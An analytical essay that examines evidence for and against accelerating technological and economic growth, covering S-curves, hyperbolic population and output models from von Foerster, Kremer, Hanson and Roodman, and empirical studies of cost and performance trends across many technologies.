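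In his 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec on the mathematics of the singularity, Kurzweil doubted that growth would reach a literal infinity. He had already written in his essay that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the break exists only from the limited viewpoint of people today. He later explained that he had in mind a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinite density. This weakens the contrast that Quiroz-Gutierrez drew between Altman's gradual singularity and Kurzweil's unmistakable break. Altman and Kurzweil describe much the same kind of curve, and Kurzweil expects its later stages to feel like a rupture.

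Modis doubted the double exponential. He pointed out that calculations per second per dollar is a ratio of rising performance to falling cost, and he thought each followed an S-curve. If performance grows at rate *a* and cost eventually falls at rate *b*, the growth rate of the ratio climbs from *a* and levels off at *a* + *b*. For a few decades, this growth rate could appear to be rising without end.

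### The S-curve

The simplest S-curve comes from the logistic equation:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the quantity, M is its ceiling and α is the growth rate it starts with. Growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left, as when a rumour spreads in proportion to the people who have heard it and the people who have not. The solution is

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

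where t₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost exactly the exponential Me^(α(t − t₀)).

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, holds that all natural growth follows S-curves, which level off at a ceiling. Everyone in the dispute agrees that growth must end somewhere, so his case depends on the ceiling being close. He estimated the ceiling from Kurzweil's claim that technology is at the "knee" of its curve, where growth appears to turn sharply upward. In three examples (American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip), he judged that the apparent knee came when growth had reached between 7% and 13% of its ceiling. If technology was at its knee, it could grow at most another fourteenfold, too little for a singularity.

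This is the weakest part of his case, because he had already shown that the knee has no fixed place. His 2006 examples put it anywhere from 3% to 28% of the ceiling. The transistor example is also circular, because he assumed the ceiling instead of observing it. In the earlier article he assumed that five more doublings remained, and in the later one three. He placed the knee at the present day both times, so the figure rose from 3% to 12.5% only because he assumed fewer doublings were left.

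In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that he had made the same point about S-curves in his book, and that most of the chapter's examples had nothing to do with his thesis. Those examples include gross domestic product, car accidents, AIDS deaths and the number of internet users. Kurzweil's law concerns the capacity and price of information technology, whereas the number of people doing anything is bound to level off.

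S-curves have a mixed record in forecasting. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and predicted a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, a share they reached in the mid-1990s. His curve for oil closely fitted more than a century of data and implied that yearly American output would keep falling from its peak around 1970, but shale drilling later took output above that peak. The curve may have been right about the old wells, but the new extraction method had started a second S-curve.

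### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil relies on such successions. He counts five computing technologies since the 1890 census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and when one neared its limit, the next took over.

Suppose that a new technology reaches its midpoint every ten years and that each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last. If S(t) is the shape of one S-curve, the total is

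F(t) = … + S(t) + 10·S(t − 10) + 100·S(t − 20) + …

Ten years later, each term is ten times what the term before it is now, so F(t + 10) = 10·F(t). The total therefore grows tenfold every decade, with small ripples around an exponential, even though each technology levels off. For the sum to stay finite, each technology must grow faster in its early years than the total does. The table assumes that each technology initially grows at 50% a year, compounded continuously, and the last column includes the technologies before and after the three shown.

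| Year | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | All technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 68 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 680 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 6,800 |

So overall progress need not flatten just because every individual technology does. Growth is super-exponential if each successor brings the same tenfold gain and the intervals between them keep shrinking, but total progress levels off if each ceiling is a smaller multiple of the one before.

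Modis expects total progress to flatten. He argues that successive S-curves form a larger S-curve, and that the smaller curves last longest in the middle and get shorter towards both ends. He therefore reads shrinking product cycles as a sign of exhaustion, while Kurzweil reads shorter intervals between breakthroughs as a sign of acceleration. To tell which reading is right, we also need to know the size of each step. Modis estimated that if a computer maker changes its product names three times as often as it used to, the technology is about 87% exhausted. He applied the method to Microsoft Windows, taking the long-lived Windows XP as the midpoint, but Windows 10 later went even longer without a successor.

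### Whether the next step costs more

A succession of S-curves continues only if people keep finding new ones, which the AI researcher François Chollet argued is increasingly hard. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observed that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the 20th century, yet physics did not seem to advance more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. In his view, science progresses linearly because exponentially growing resources only just make up for discoveries becoming exponentially harder.

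He supported this with a toy model. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact within that limit. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

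The second figure is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second, so this is not the exponential decline Chollet called it. An exponential would fall by the same percentage each time. In the model, researchers first take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort, and an approximate solution makes total impact proportional to the square root of total effort. This solution predicts 816, 338 and 259 points, close to his results, and holds for roughly the first 17 researchers. After about 50 researchers, no discoveries remain. Under a square-root law, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the growth rate until the field runs low on discoveries. Research therefore gets harder in the model, but the model does not produce the linear progress it was meant to explain.

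Chollet also considered an AI that rewrites itself. He assumed that each discovery adds less knowledge than the last by a constant factor, so total knowledge approaches a limit. The AI's speed then levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress fades to nothing. If the square-root law replaces this assumption, an AI that has discovered twice as much works twice as fast, but each further gain takes twice the effort. These effects cancel, so progress is linear until ideas run short. Chollet's conclusion about AI partly holds, since linear progress is not an explosion. The square-root law corresponds to returns to research of 0.5, the bottom of the range that Eth and Davidson gave for AI software.

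Chollet had no data for the model and told readers to treat it as something from "a random blog". He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied the evidence. In 2026, however, Collison told Stripe's investors that the singularity had begun.

The amount of progress depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Chollet judged that libraries of algorithms had become only a few times better since 1960. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Chollet and Kurzweil could both be right, since a few new ideas can make a program thousands of times faster.

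### Where the ceiling lies

Vinge, replying to Modis in the same volume, argued that an S-curve would prevent a singularity only if progress leveled off before reaching the computing and software needed for superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil, reasoning from the physics of computation, thought that another trillionfold improvement or more was possible.

Early data can hardly locate a ceiling. When an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). The gap is about 1% when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling, and 15% when it is at 13%, which Modis considers large enough to notice. If the data are uncertain by 5%, any ceiling more than about 21 times the present level looks the same as no ceiling. An exponential fitted cumulative American oil production about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when production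 had reached around a fifth of the ceiling Modis later estimated.

World population is a more extreme example. Modis fitted an S-curve to data from 1900 to 2009 and got a ceiling of about 9 billion. When he used data from the year 0 to 2000 in 50-year steps, which hide the recent slowdown, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion. He put the uncertainty at up to 75% either way, but even the low end is more than 400 billion. Such error margins assume that the data follow a single S-curve, and if they don't, the estimate can be off by far more than noise would explain.

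Scott Alexander discusses the popular version of the argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that all exponentials eventually flatten, but not that they do so just when someone makes a forecast. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level out, but the rates kept falling. Official forecasts of solar power also predicted a leveling off too early, as did an S-curve fitted in early 2026 to the length of tasks that AI can complete. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show how often early flattening happens. He also includes airspeed records, which did level off. They rose through several generations of engines and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

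He argues that the best way to predict a plateau is to understand what produces the trend, as epidemiologists can when they know how many people remain to be infected. When nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/(7 + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more years. He dates rapid AI progress from 2019, which gives even odds that the trend lasts at least another seven years and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

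The answer depends on the starting date. Someone who counts from the calculating machines of 1890 would expect growth in computing to last more than another century. Lindy's law also applies to any change in a trend's shape, upward or downward. A person who knows nothing about how AI progress works should therefore be as reluctant to predict an explosion as a plateau, and predicting either one requires a model of what drives the growth.

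## Whether many fields share one rate of progress

A model of what drives growth must specify what is growing. Engineers measure each field in its own unit, but Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade assumes technology has a single speed. The cybernetics researcher Heylighen gives typical examples of these measurements in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. The real price of food fell by 75% in half a century. Magellan's ships took more than two years to sail round the world, and a supersonic plane can circle it in less than a day. A courier who took a month to deliver a letter carried about 0.03 bits a second, while optical cables carry billions.

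These figures amount to annual growth of about 3% for food, 1% to 2% for travel and 13% for data. Heylighen treats them as signs of one acceleration, which he extrapolates to a singularity around 2040. But the three fields grow at different rates, and giving them a common rate requires choosing how to combine them.

### How the method of combining fields decides the answer

Let A_i be the level of field *i* and w_i its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A flexible way to combine the fields into one measure M is

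M = (Σ w_i A_i^p)^(1/p)

The number *p* sets how far strong fields make up for weak ones. When *p* is 1, M is a weighted sum, and a large gain in any field raises it. As *p* approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the levels together. When *p* is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the levels of the weaker fields. When *p* is very negative, M depends almost entirely on the weakest field.

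Now suppose that each field grows at its own constant rate g_i. Field *i*'s share of the sum inside the brackets is

s_i = w_i A_i^p / Σ w_j A_j^p

and the growth rate of M is the average of the fields' rates, weighted by these shares:

G = Σ s_i g_i

The shares change over time. A_i^p grows at the rate pg_i and the whole sum at pG, so each share grows at the rate p(g_i − G). The overall growth rate therefore changes at

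dG/dt = Σ g_i s_i p(g_i − G) = p Σ s_i (g_i − G)²

The last sum is the share-weighted variance of the growth rates, which measures how far apart they are. It is positive whenever the fields grow at different rates, so the sign of *p* alone determines whether overall progress speeds up or slows down.

Take two equally weighted fields that both start at 1 and grow continuously, one at 5% a year and the other at 40%:

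| Method | Overall growth rate in year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Level in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (*p* = 1) | 22.5% | 35% | 39% | 40% | 28 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 9.5 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 22.5% | 10% | 6% | 5% | 3.2 |

Two people could agree on every fact about both fields and still disagree about whether technology as a whole is accelerating. The same disagreement can arise within one field, as in the chess example, where the answer depended on whether progress was measured in Elo points or odds. It also arises with AI test scores.

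The units also matter. Suppose we use the sum and measure the fast field in a unit that makes it a thousandth of the total at the start. The total is then growing at 6% a year after ten years, 23% after twenty and 39% after thirty. A chart of the total would appear to show a trend break, although neither field has changed its pace, and a different unit would move the apparent break to a different decade. Only the geometric mean avoids this problem, because a new unit just multiplies M by a constant. Its growth rate still depends on the weights. It is 8.5% a year when the slow field has 90% of the weight and 36.5% when the fast field does.

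This kind of acceleration has a limit, because the total's growth rate is an average of the fields' rates and can't exceed that of the fastest field. A fixed list of fields with constant growth rates can produce super-exponential growth for a time, but never a mathematical singularity. A singularity would require the fields' growth rates to rise, or ever faster new fields to keep appearing.

### What productivity and output measure

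Economists measure total output, which for the whole world is called gross world product, by weighting each product by its share of spending rather than choosing weights by hand. If the A_i are quantities of goods and M describes how much people value them together, the shares s_i in the formula are these spending shares. The value of *p* depends on how readily people replace one good with another. Overall growth speeds up when people spend a growing share of their income on the goods that improve fastest, and slows down when those goods become cheap and take up less of the budget. In the harmonic case above, the fast field's share falls from 50% to 3% in ten years.

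Total output also rises when more people work or firms build more factories. To isolate the effect of technology, economists subtract the growth that extra labour and capital explain and call the remainder total factor productivity. If output grows by 3% and the added labour and capital account for 2%, productivity has grown by 1%. This remainder includes the effects of better management and laws as well as better machines.

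In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, the economic historian Mokyr (2017) argues that such measures suit "a wheat-and-steel economy" and miss much of what technology now does, because they poorly capture new products, rising quality and services such as preventive medicine. He cites William Nordhaus's finding that economists had failed to measure the true fall in the price of light. Output statistics record only what buyers pay for a new iPhone, but Mokyr repeats a half-joking estimate by the economist Brad DeLong that building one with the technology of 1957 would cost $150 trillion.

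Mokyr's more important claim is that the gap between actual and measured growth is widening, because faster innovation produces more of what the statistics miss. A constant gap would lower measured growth but wouldn't hide a change in it. If he is right, technology could be accelerating even while measured productivity holds steady.

Measured productivity may not grow exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence in *Is Growth Additive?* that American productivity rises by a similar amount each year rather than a similar percentage, which would mean its growth rate is falling.

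Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) found that the size of yearly gains increased at breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The blog The Roots of Progress replied that long-term growth is clearly faster than linear, so the frequency and size of such breaks are what matter. A series of straight segments, like a series of S-curves, can add up to exponential or faster growth.

### World population and Friday, 13 November 2026

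Before about 1800, most people lived near subsistence, and better technology mainly increased the population rather than income per person. Population can therefore serve as a proxy for technology over much longer periods than any productivity statistic covers.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding makes most species compete, whereas people can communicate and join forces, so a larger human population might grow faster. The result was

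N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where T is the number of years left before a fixed date. The exponent is so close to 1 that population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The best-fitting date was late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They announced, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The formula predicted population well for a while. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that, population fell far behind. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6 billion, and 23 billion for 2019, when there were fewer than 8 billion. On the predicted date, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

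The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave this kind of curve an economic explanation. His simplest model has three steps:

1. Land is limited, so population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology raises the number of people the land can support. If P is population, A is technology and output is AP^α, with α below 1, then population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.
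2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. The growth rate of technology is therefore gP, where g is the inventiveness of one person.
3. Together these give population a growth rate of gP/(1 − α), which is proportional to population itself.

The third step is the equation for hyperbolic growth, which Kremer tested on population estimates going back to 1 million BC. The population growth rate rises from about 0.0003% a year in the earliest period to 0.06% just after the year 1, 0.8% around 1900 and 2% in the 1960s. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people later had faster technological change. This second test is valuable because it does not depend on the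 shape of the world population curve.

### One curve or several steps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned from population to world output and found that a hyperbola fitted it poorly. In a version he revised in 2000, the best hyperbola became infinite in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. Three exponentials, combined with essentially the formula given above for M, missed by only 1.7%:

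| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Became the largest part | *p* at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.09 |

Each mode in this model grows at a constant rate. World growth accelerates because a faster mode, tiny at first, gradually makes up more of the total, as the fast field did in the example with two fields. The value of *p* determines how abruptly this happens. With *p* at 0.09, industry's share takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, so in Hanson's model the industrial revolution is still under way.

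His model can now be checked against two more decades of data. It implies that world output would grow about 5% a year after 2000 and double in 13 years, but the doubling took 19 years.

Hanson also considered what the next growth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Each had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before, so the next might double the economy about every two weeks, and he thought it would probably arrive within a century. The estimate looks precise, but it is based on only three earlier ratios, one of which compares the spread of human hunters with the growth of animal brains.

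The economist David Roodman returned to a single curve but added chance. In his model, the growth rate of world output Y is sY^B, where s is a constant, with adjustments for depreciation and random shocks such as plagues. Without those adjustments, this is Ord's equation with *r* equal to 1 + B, so growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above 0. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the one before.

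*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives 2047 as the median year in which modeled economic output becomes infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make infinite output merely possible, but in the fitted model it was almost certain.

He then tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing the next figure with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to them. The model therefore underestimates how abruptly growth rose in the 19th century and overestimates recent growth. Roodman concluded that the 19th century probably broke with the past, which favours Hanson's steps over a single smooth curve.

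Roodman's theoretical argument is stronger than his forecast. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. If the economy reinvests in the same proportions, every input triples in the next generation and output multiplies by nine, to 36. Growth accelerates because an idea raises the productivity of everything else at once. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, usually technology or labour, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

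### How much the early data can support

These studies are less independent than they look. DeLong (1998) built his output series from Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used DeLong's. Roodman's first data point, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Most of the figures before modern times go back to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), even Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on that atlas for the years before 1500.

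Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph. He accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single change from slow to fast growth fitted at least as well. He also examined archaeological estimates and judged the best-founded data to be weak evidence against a hyperbolic trend.

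A small error in the population estimates can remove part of the acceleration. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% larger than his estimate of 170 million, those rates would be 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth would have slowed. Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for these fifteen centuries are too noisy to use and that the real errors could easily be larger than this.

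He still preferred continuous acceleration because a curve that follows one rule needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate exponentials, and because growth kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. He accepted that apparent breaks can occur when a small group grows faster than the rest of the world until it makes up a large part of the total.

Roodman answered, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is exactly proportional to output, which means a B of 1. Any B above 0 leads to a mathematical singularity. Roodman was open to the view that growth accelerates in episodes, but pointed out that this does not rule out a singularity. If each of Hanson's modes gave way to a much faster one, the intervals between them would shrink towards zero. That is true if the modes continue, but there have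 been too few transitions to estimate whether another is coming.

The poor data weaken the case for one specific curve much more than the case for acceleration. No plausible error could make growth in the Stone Age as fast as growth in 1960, because at 2% a year a population of 4 million would pass 8 billion in under four centuries. The data cannot show whether growth rose gradually or in a few steps between the Stone Age and 1960.

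### When the acceleration stopped, and why

The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, shows the slowdown in the time taken to add each billion people. The third billion took 29 years, the next three took 15, 13 and 12, and the seventh took 13. Some hyperbolic models end around when growth began to slow. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), for example, covers the years from 1 to 1973.

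Income in the richest countries stopped accelerating long before world output did. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. World output kept accelerating partly because the population was growing faster and partly because poorer countries were catching up.

Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration had to end. Population can't grow arbitrarily fast, so technology eventually grows faster than population and people become richer. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children, so Kremer expected prosperity, not famine, to slow population growth.

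Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain both the acceleration of growth over 10,000 years and the steady growth of the leading economies over the last 150 years. A related post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, adds that models like Charles Jones's, in which ideas get harder to find, also fit the fact that growth rates haven't risen since 1880.

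Roodman was less satisfied with population as the explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Part of the reason is that a country can use ideas from anywhere. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich even though it invented little of the technology it uses. The number of people working on new ideas worldwide matters more than the population of any one country, and that number can grow even when birth rates fall.

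The end of the acceleration also explains why the dates of extrapolated singularities keep moving later. On a hyperbolic curve, the time left before the singularity is 1/(B × growth rate). For population, with B equal to 1, the 1968 growth rate of 2.1% put the singularity 48 years away, in 2016. By 2020 the rate had fallen to about 1.05%, which put the singularity in 2115, about a century later than the 1968 rate had implied.

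The same check applies to Roodman's forecast. If shocks and depreciation are left out, his formula has world output becoming infinite in 2047 only if output was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged under 4% since 2000. At the actual rate, the formula puts infinity 50 years away, and it will stay 50 years away as long as growth stays at that rate.

Such dates have a long history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal extraction, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date has passed, as have the 2004 date from the hyperbola Hanson rejected and the Friday von Foerster predicted.

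Growth could still accelerate again despite these failures. Each forecast assumed that the process behind the old trend would continue, and a close fit to the past could not test that assumption. Roodman interprets the infinity in his model as a sign that growth is unstable and might explode or collapse, and he considers AI the most likely cause of an explosion. The population record makes it plausible that more researchers speed up progress, but it does not show how many machine researchers a given amount of output would fund, or how quickly they would run short of ideas.

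## What long records of many technologies show

Estimates of ancient population and output depend heavily on guesswork. Individual technologies have better records, because firms and engineers noted prices and performance year by year. Most of these records cover only a few decades, but they allow a more direct test of whether a field's growth rate stays constant.

### Costs as random walks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies, most of them from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including corn, crude oil and nuclear power. The other 53 include computer hardware, DNA sequencing, household goods, food and a large number of industrial chemicals. Their rates differ widely:

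| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| PVC plastic | 7% | 10 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

The model treats each technology's cost as a random walk around an exponential:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is the technology's own average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock. Without shocks, the cost would fall exponentially. With them, a bad year has a permanent effect. If a shortage raises the cost by 20%, the model predicts that the cost will fall from the higher level at the usual percentage rate, without returning to the old trend line. Each shock is a small jump, but μ never changes, so the model contains no trend breaks.

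Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from each possible year in each record, using only the data up to that year. They estimated μ from the last five yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew about as fast as the model predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other. When they used up to 16 yearly changes instead of five, the errors shrank roughly as they should if μ were constant. This is good evidence for steady rates, because old data would mislead a forecaster if rates kept changing.

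The forecasts were still rough. For a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with the fluctuations typical of that rate, the formulas imply that a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes is typically wrong by a factor of two, while the expected improvement is only a factor of 2.7. Some evidence suggested that progress was slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though few records are long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also saw several clear trend breaks in their data. They did not model these breaks, but the forecast errors include their effects, and they concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

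### From 28 measured fields to 1,757 predicted ones

Another group, around the MIT engineer Christopher Magee, measured technical performance by domain, where a domain consists of devices that do one job using one body of knowledge. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found that an exponential curve fitted the performance record well in all 28 domains they studied. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, reported rates of roughly 3% to 65% a year. Performance therefore doubles in about 23 years in the slowest domain and in little more than one year in the fastest.

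Basnet and Magee also tried to explain why some fields improve faster than others. In their model, inventors in every field draw on a common stock of working ideas, which grows exponentially because people combine old ideas into new ones. Fields differ in how much they gain from a new idea. When a machine's parts strongly affect one another, improving one part can disturb several others, so fewer ideas are usable. Chips that process information are easier to divide into independent parts than machines that carry power, which have to deal with waste heat and limits on weight. Fields also differ because a given change in size improves some devices much more than others. If the model is right, a faster flow of ideas would speed up every field but leave the large differences between them.

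Few fields have performance records long enough to measure. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, therefore predicted the rates of other fields from patents. They sorted more than five million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 domains. For each patent they calculated its centrality, a score between 0 and 1 for how often it lies on the chains of citations that link other patents. In 30 technologies with measured rates, domains with more central patents had improved faster, and the fitted relationship was

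K = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × a correction factor

where K is the predicted yearly rate and X the domain's average centrality. Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the predicted rate by almost 1.9.

In the version published in 2021, predicted improvement rates range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. The 2020 preprint gave a range of 1.9% to 228.8%, with network-management software the fastest, and an average of 19%. Only 201 domains, mostly in software and telecommunications, were improving faster than its 36.5% estimate for computer chips.

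The highest predicted rates deserve less confidence than the general picture. The prediction of 216% is more than three times the fastest rate in the 28 measured domains, and it concerns software, where Singh and colleagues say that long performance records hardly exist. The 30 technologies behind the formula cover less than 15% of patents. The method also assumes that each domain improves at a constant rate, so its results support the claim that fields improve at very different speeds but are not evidence that each speed is steady.

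### Whether time or effort sets the pace

A steady rate of improvement could mean that a technology improves at its own pace whatever people do, or that people have increased their efforts at a steady pace. Machine researchers could speed up progress towards a singularity only if the rate depends on effort.

Under Wright's law, the best-known formula for effort, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20% and cumulative production grows by 10% a year, cost falls by 3% a year. If production growth rises to 50%, cost falls by 12% a year, and the record shows a trend break. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared this law with a simple time trend for 51 products and found that the two forecast about equally well. They expected this because cumulative production usually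 grows exponentially, and the two laws then make the same prediction.

Separating the effects of time and effort requires cases in which effort did not grow exponentially. In some of the domains Magee and colleagues studied, performance grew exponentially even though the number of patents did not. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a domain explained only about 2% of the variation in predicted rates of improvement. Both results favour time over effort, though patent counts are a crude measure of research. Singh and colleagues also cite a study of military products in the Second World War, when production surged, in which accumulated production and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. The wartime case is more informative because effort changed so abruptly. It suggests that a large increase in effort can speed up a field, though by less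 than Wright's law alone would predict.

### What a steady average can hide

Farmer and Lafond chose their records mainly by availability, which tends to favor commercially important technologies, and dropped 13 series that had shown little or no improvement. The remaining 53 can show how improving technologies improve, but not how often technologies stall. In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), the research group AI Impacts examined eleven long series by eye and counted 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of which lasted decades.

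Progress can also be uneven from year to year even when its average rate is steady. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached. They counted a year as an advance if this level improved by more than about 26%. About 78% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the improvement.

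Their method exaggerates this pattern somewhat. They let the frontier rise but never fall, and the running record of any noisy series climbs in steps even when the underlying trend is smooth. They also required each window to begin with a large gain but put no condition on the next two years. Still, a sudden good year in one capability is clearly common and is weak evidence of a trend break. M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities. Adding data on manufacturers and the range of products on sale did not improve forecasts based only on the frontier's own history.

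### A century of information technology

Over longer periods, information technology did not keep a constant rate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, analysed six series covering the storage, transmission and processing of information, each measured both by performance and by performance per dollar. Five of the six begin in the 19th century, and all of them include only record values. The curve they fitted was

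y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches 0, this becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic. The curve is the solution of dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), so 1 − λ is the exponent that Ord calls *r*. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount.

This looks like the effect of a design loop, but other causes would produce the same pattern. In Kurzweil's model, for example, rising spending accelerates progress without any automation of research. Nagy and colleagues also found that the data could not identify the type of acceleration. Two exponentials joined at a trend break fit slightly better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the margins were too small to decide the matter, and Kurzweil's double exponential was close behind. The estimated singularity dates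 were too uncertain to be useful.

Farmer and Lafond, whose computing series are much shorter, accept that Moore's law may be only an approximation that holds for 50 years or less. An exponential can fit each half-century well even if the rate rises or falls from one to the next. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, argues that chips are still improving quickly but that their growth rate is gradually declining.

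The economist William Nordhaus preferred a single break to continuous acceleration. In a 2007 study of two centuries of computing, which Nagy and colleagues quote, he found "a major break in the trend around World War II", when electronic machines began to replace mechanical calculators. Growth stayed much faster for decades, which makes this a good example of a trend break. But people designed the first electronic computers without using electronic computers, so a design loop cannot have started the faster growth. At most, computers helped sustain it later. Nagy and colleagues were more cautious about such dates and declined to treat the breakpoints in their own fits as technological revolutions.

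### Measuring jumps in years

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes an AI Impacts study that searched 37 technological trends for jumps as well as trend breaks. AI Impacts chose many of these trends because people had suggested that they contained jumps. Ten events clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

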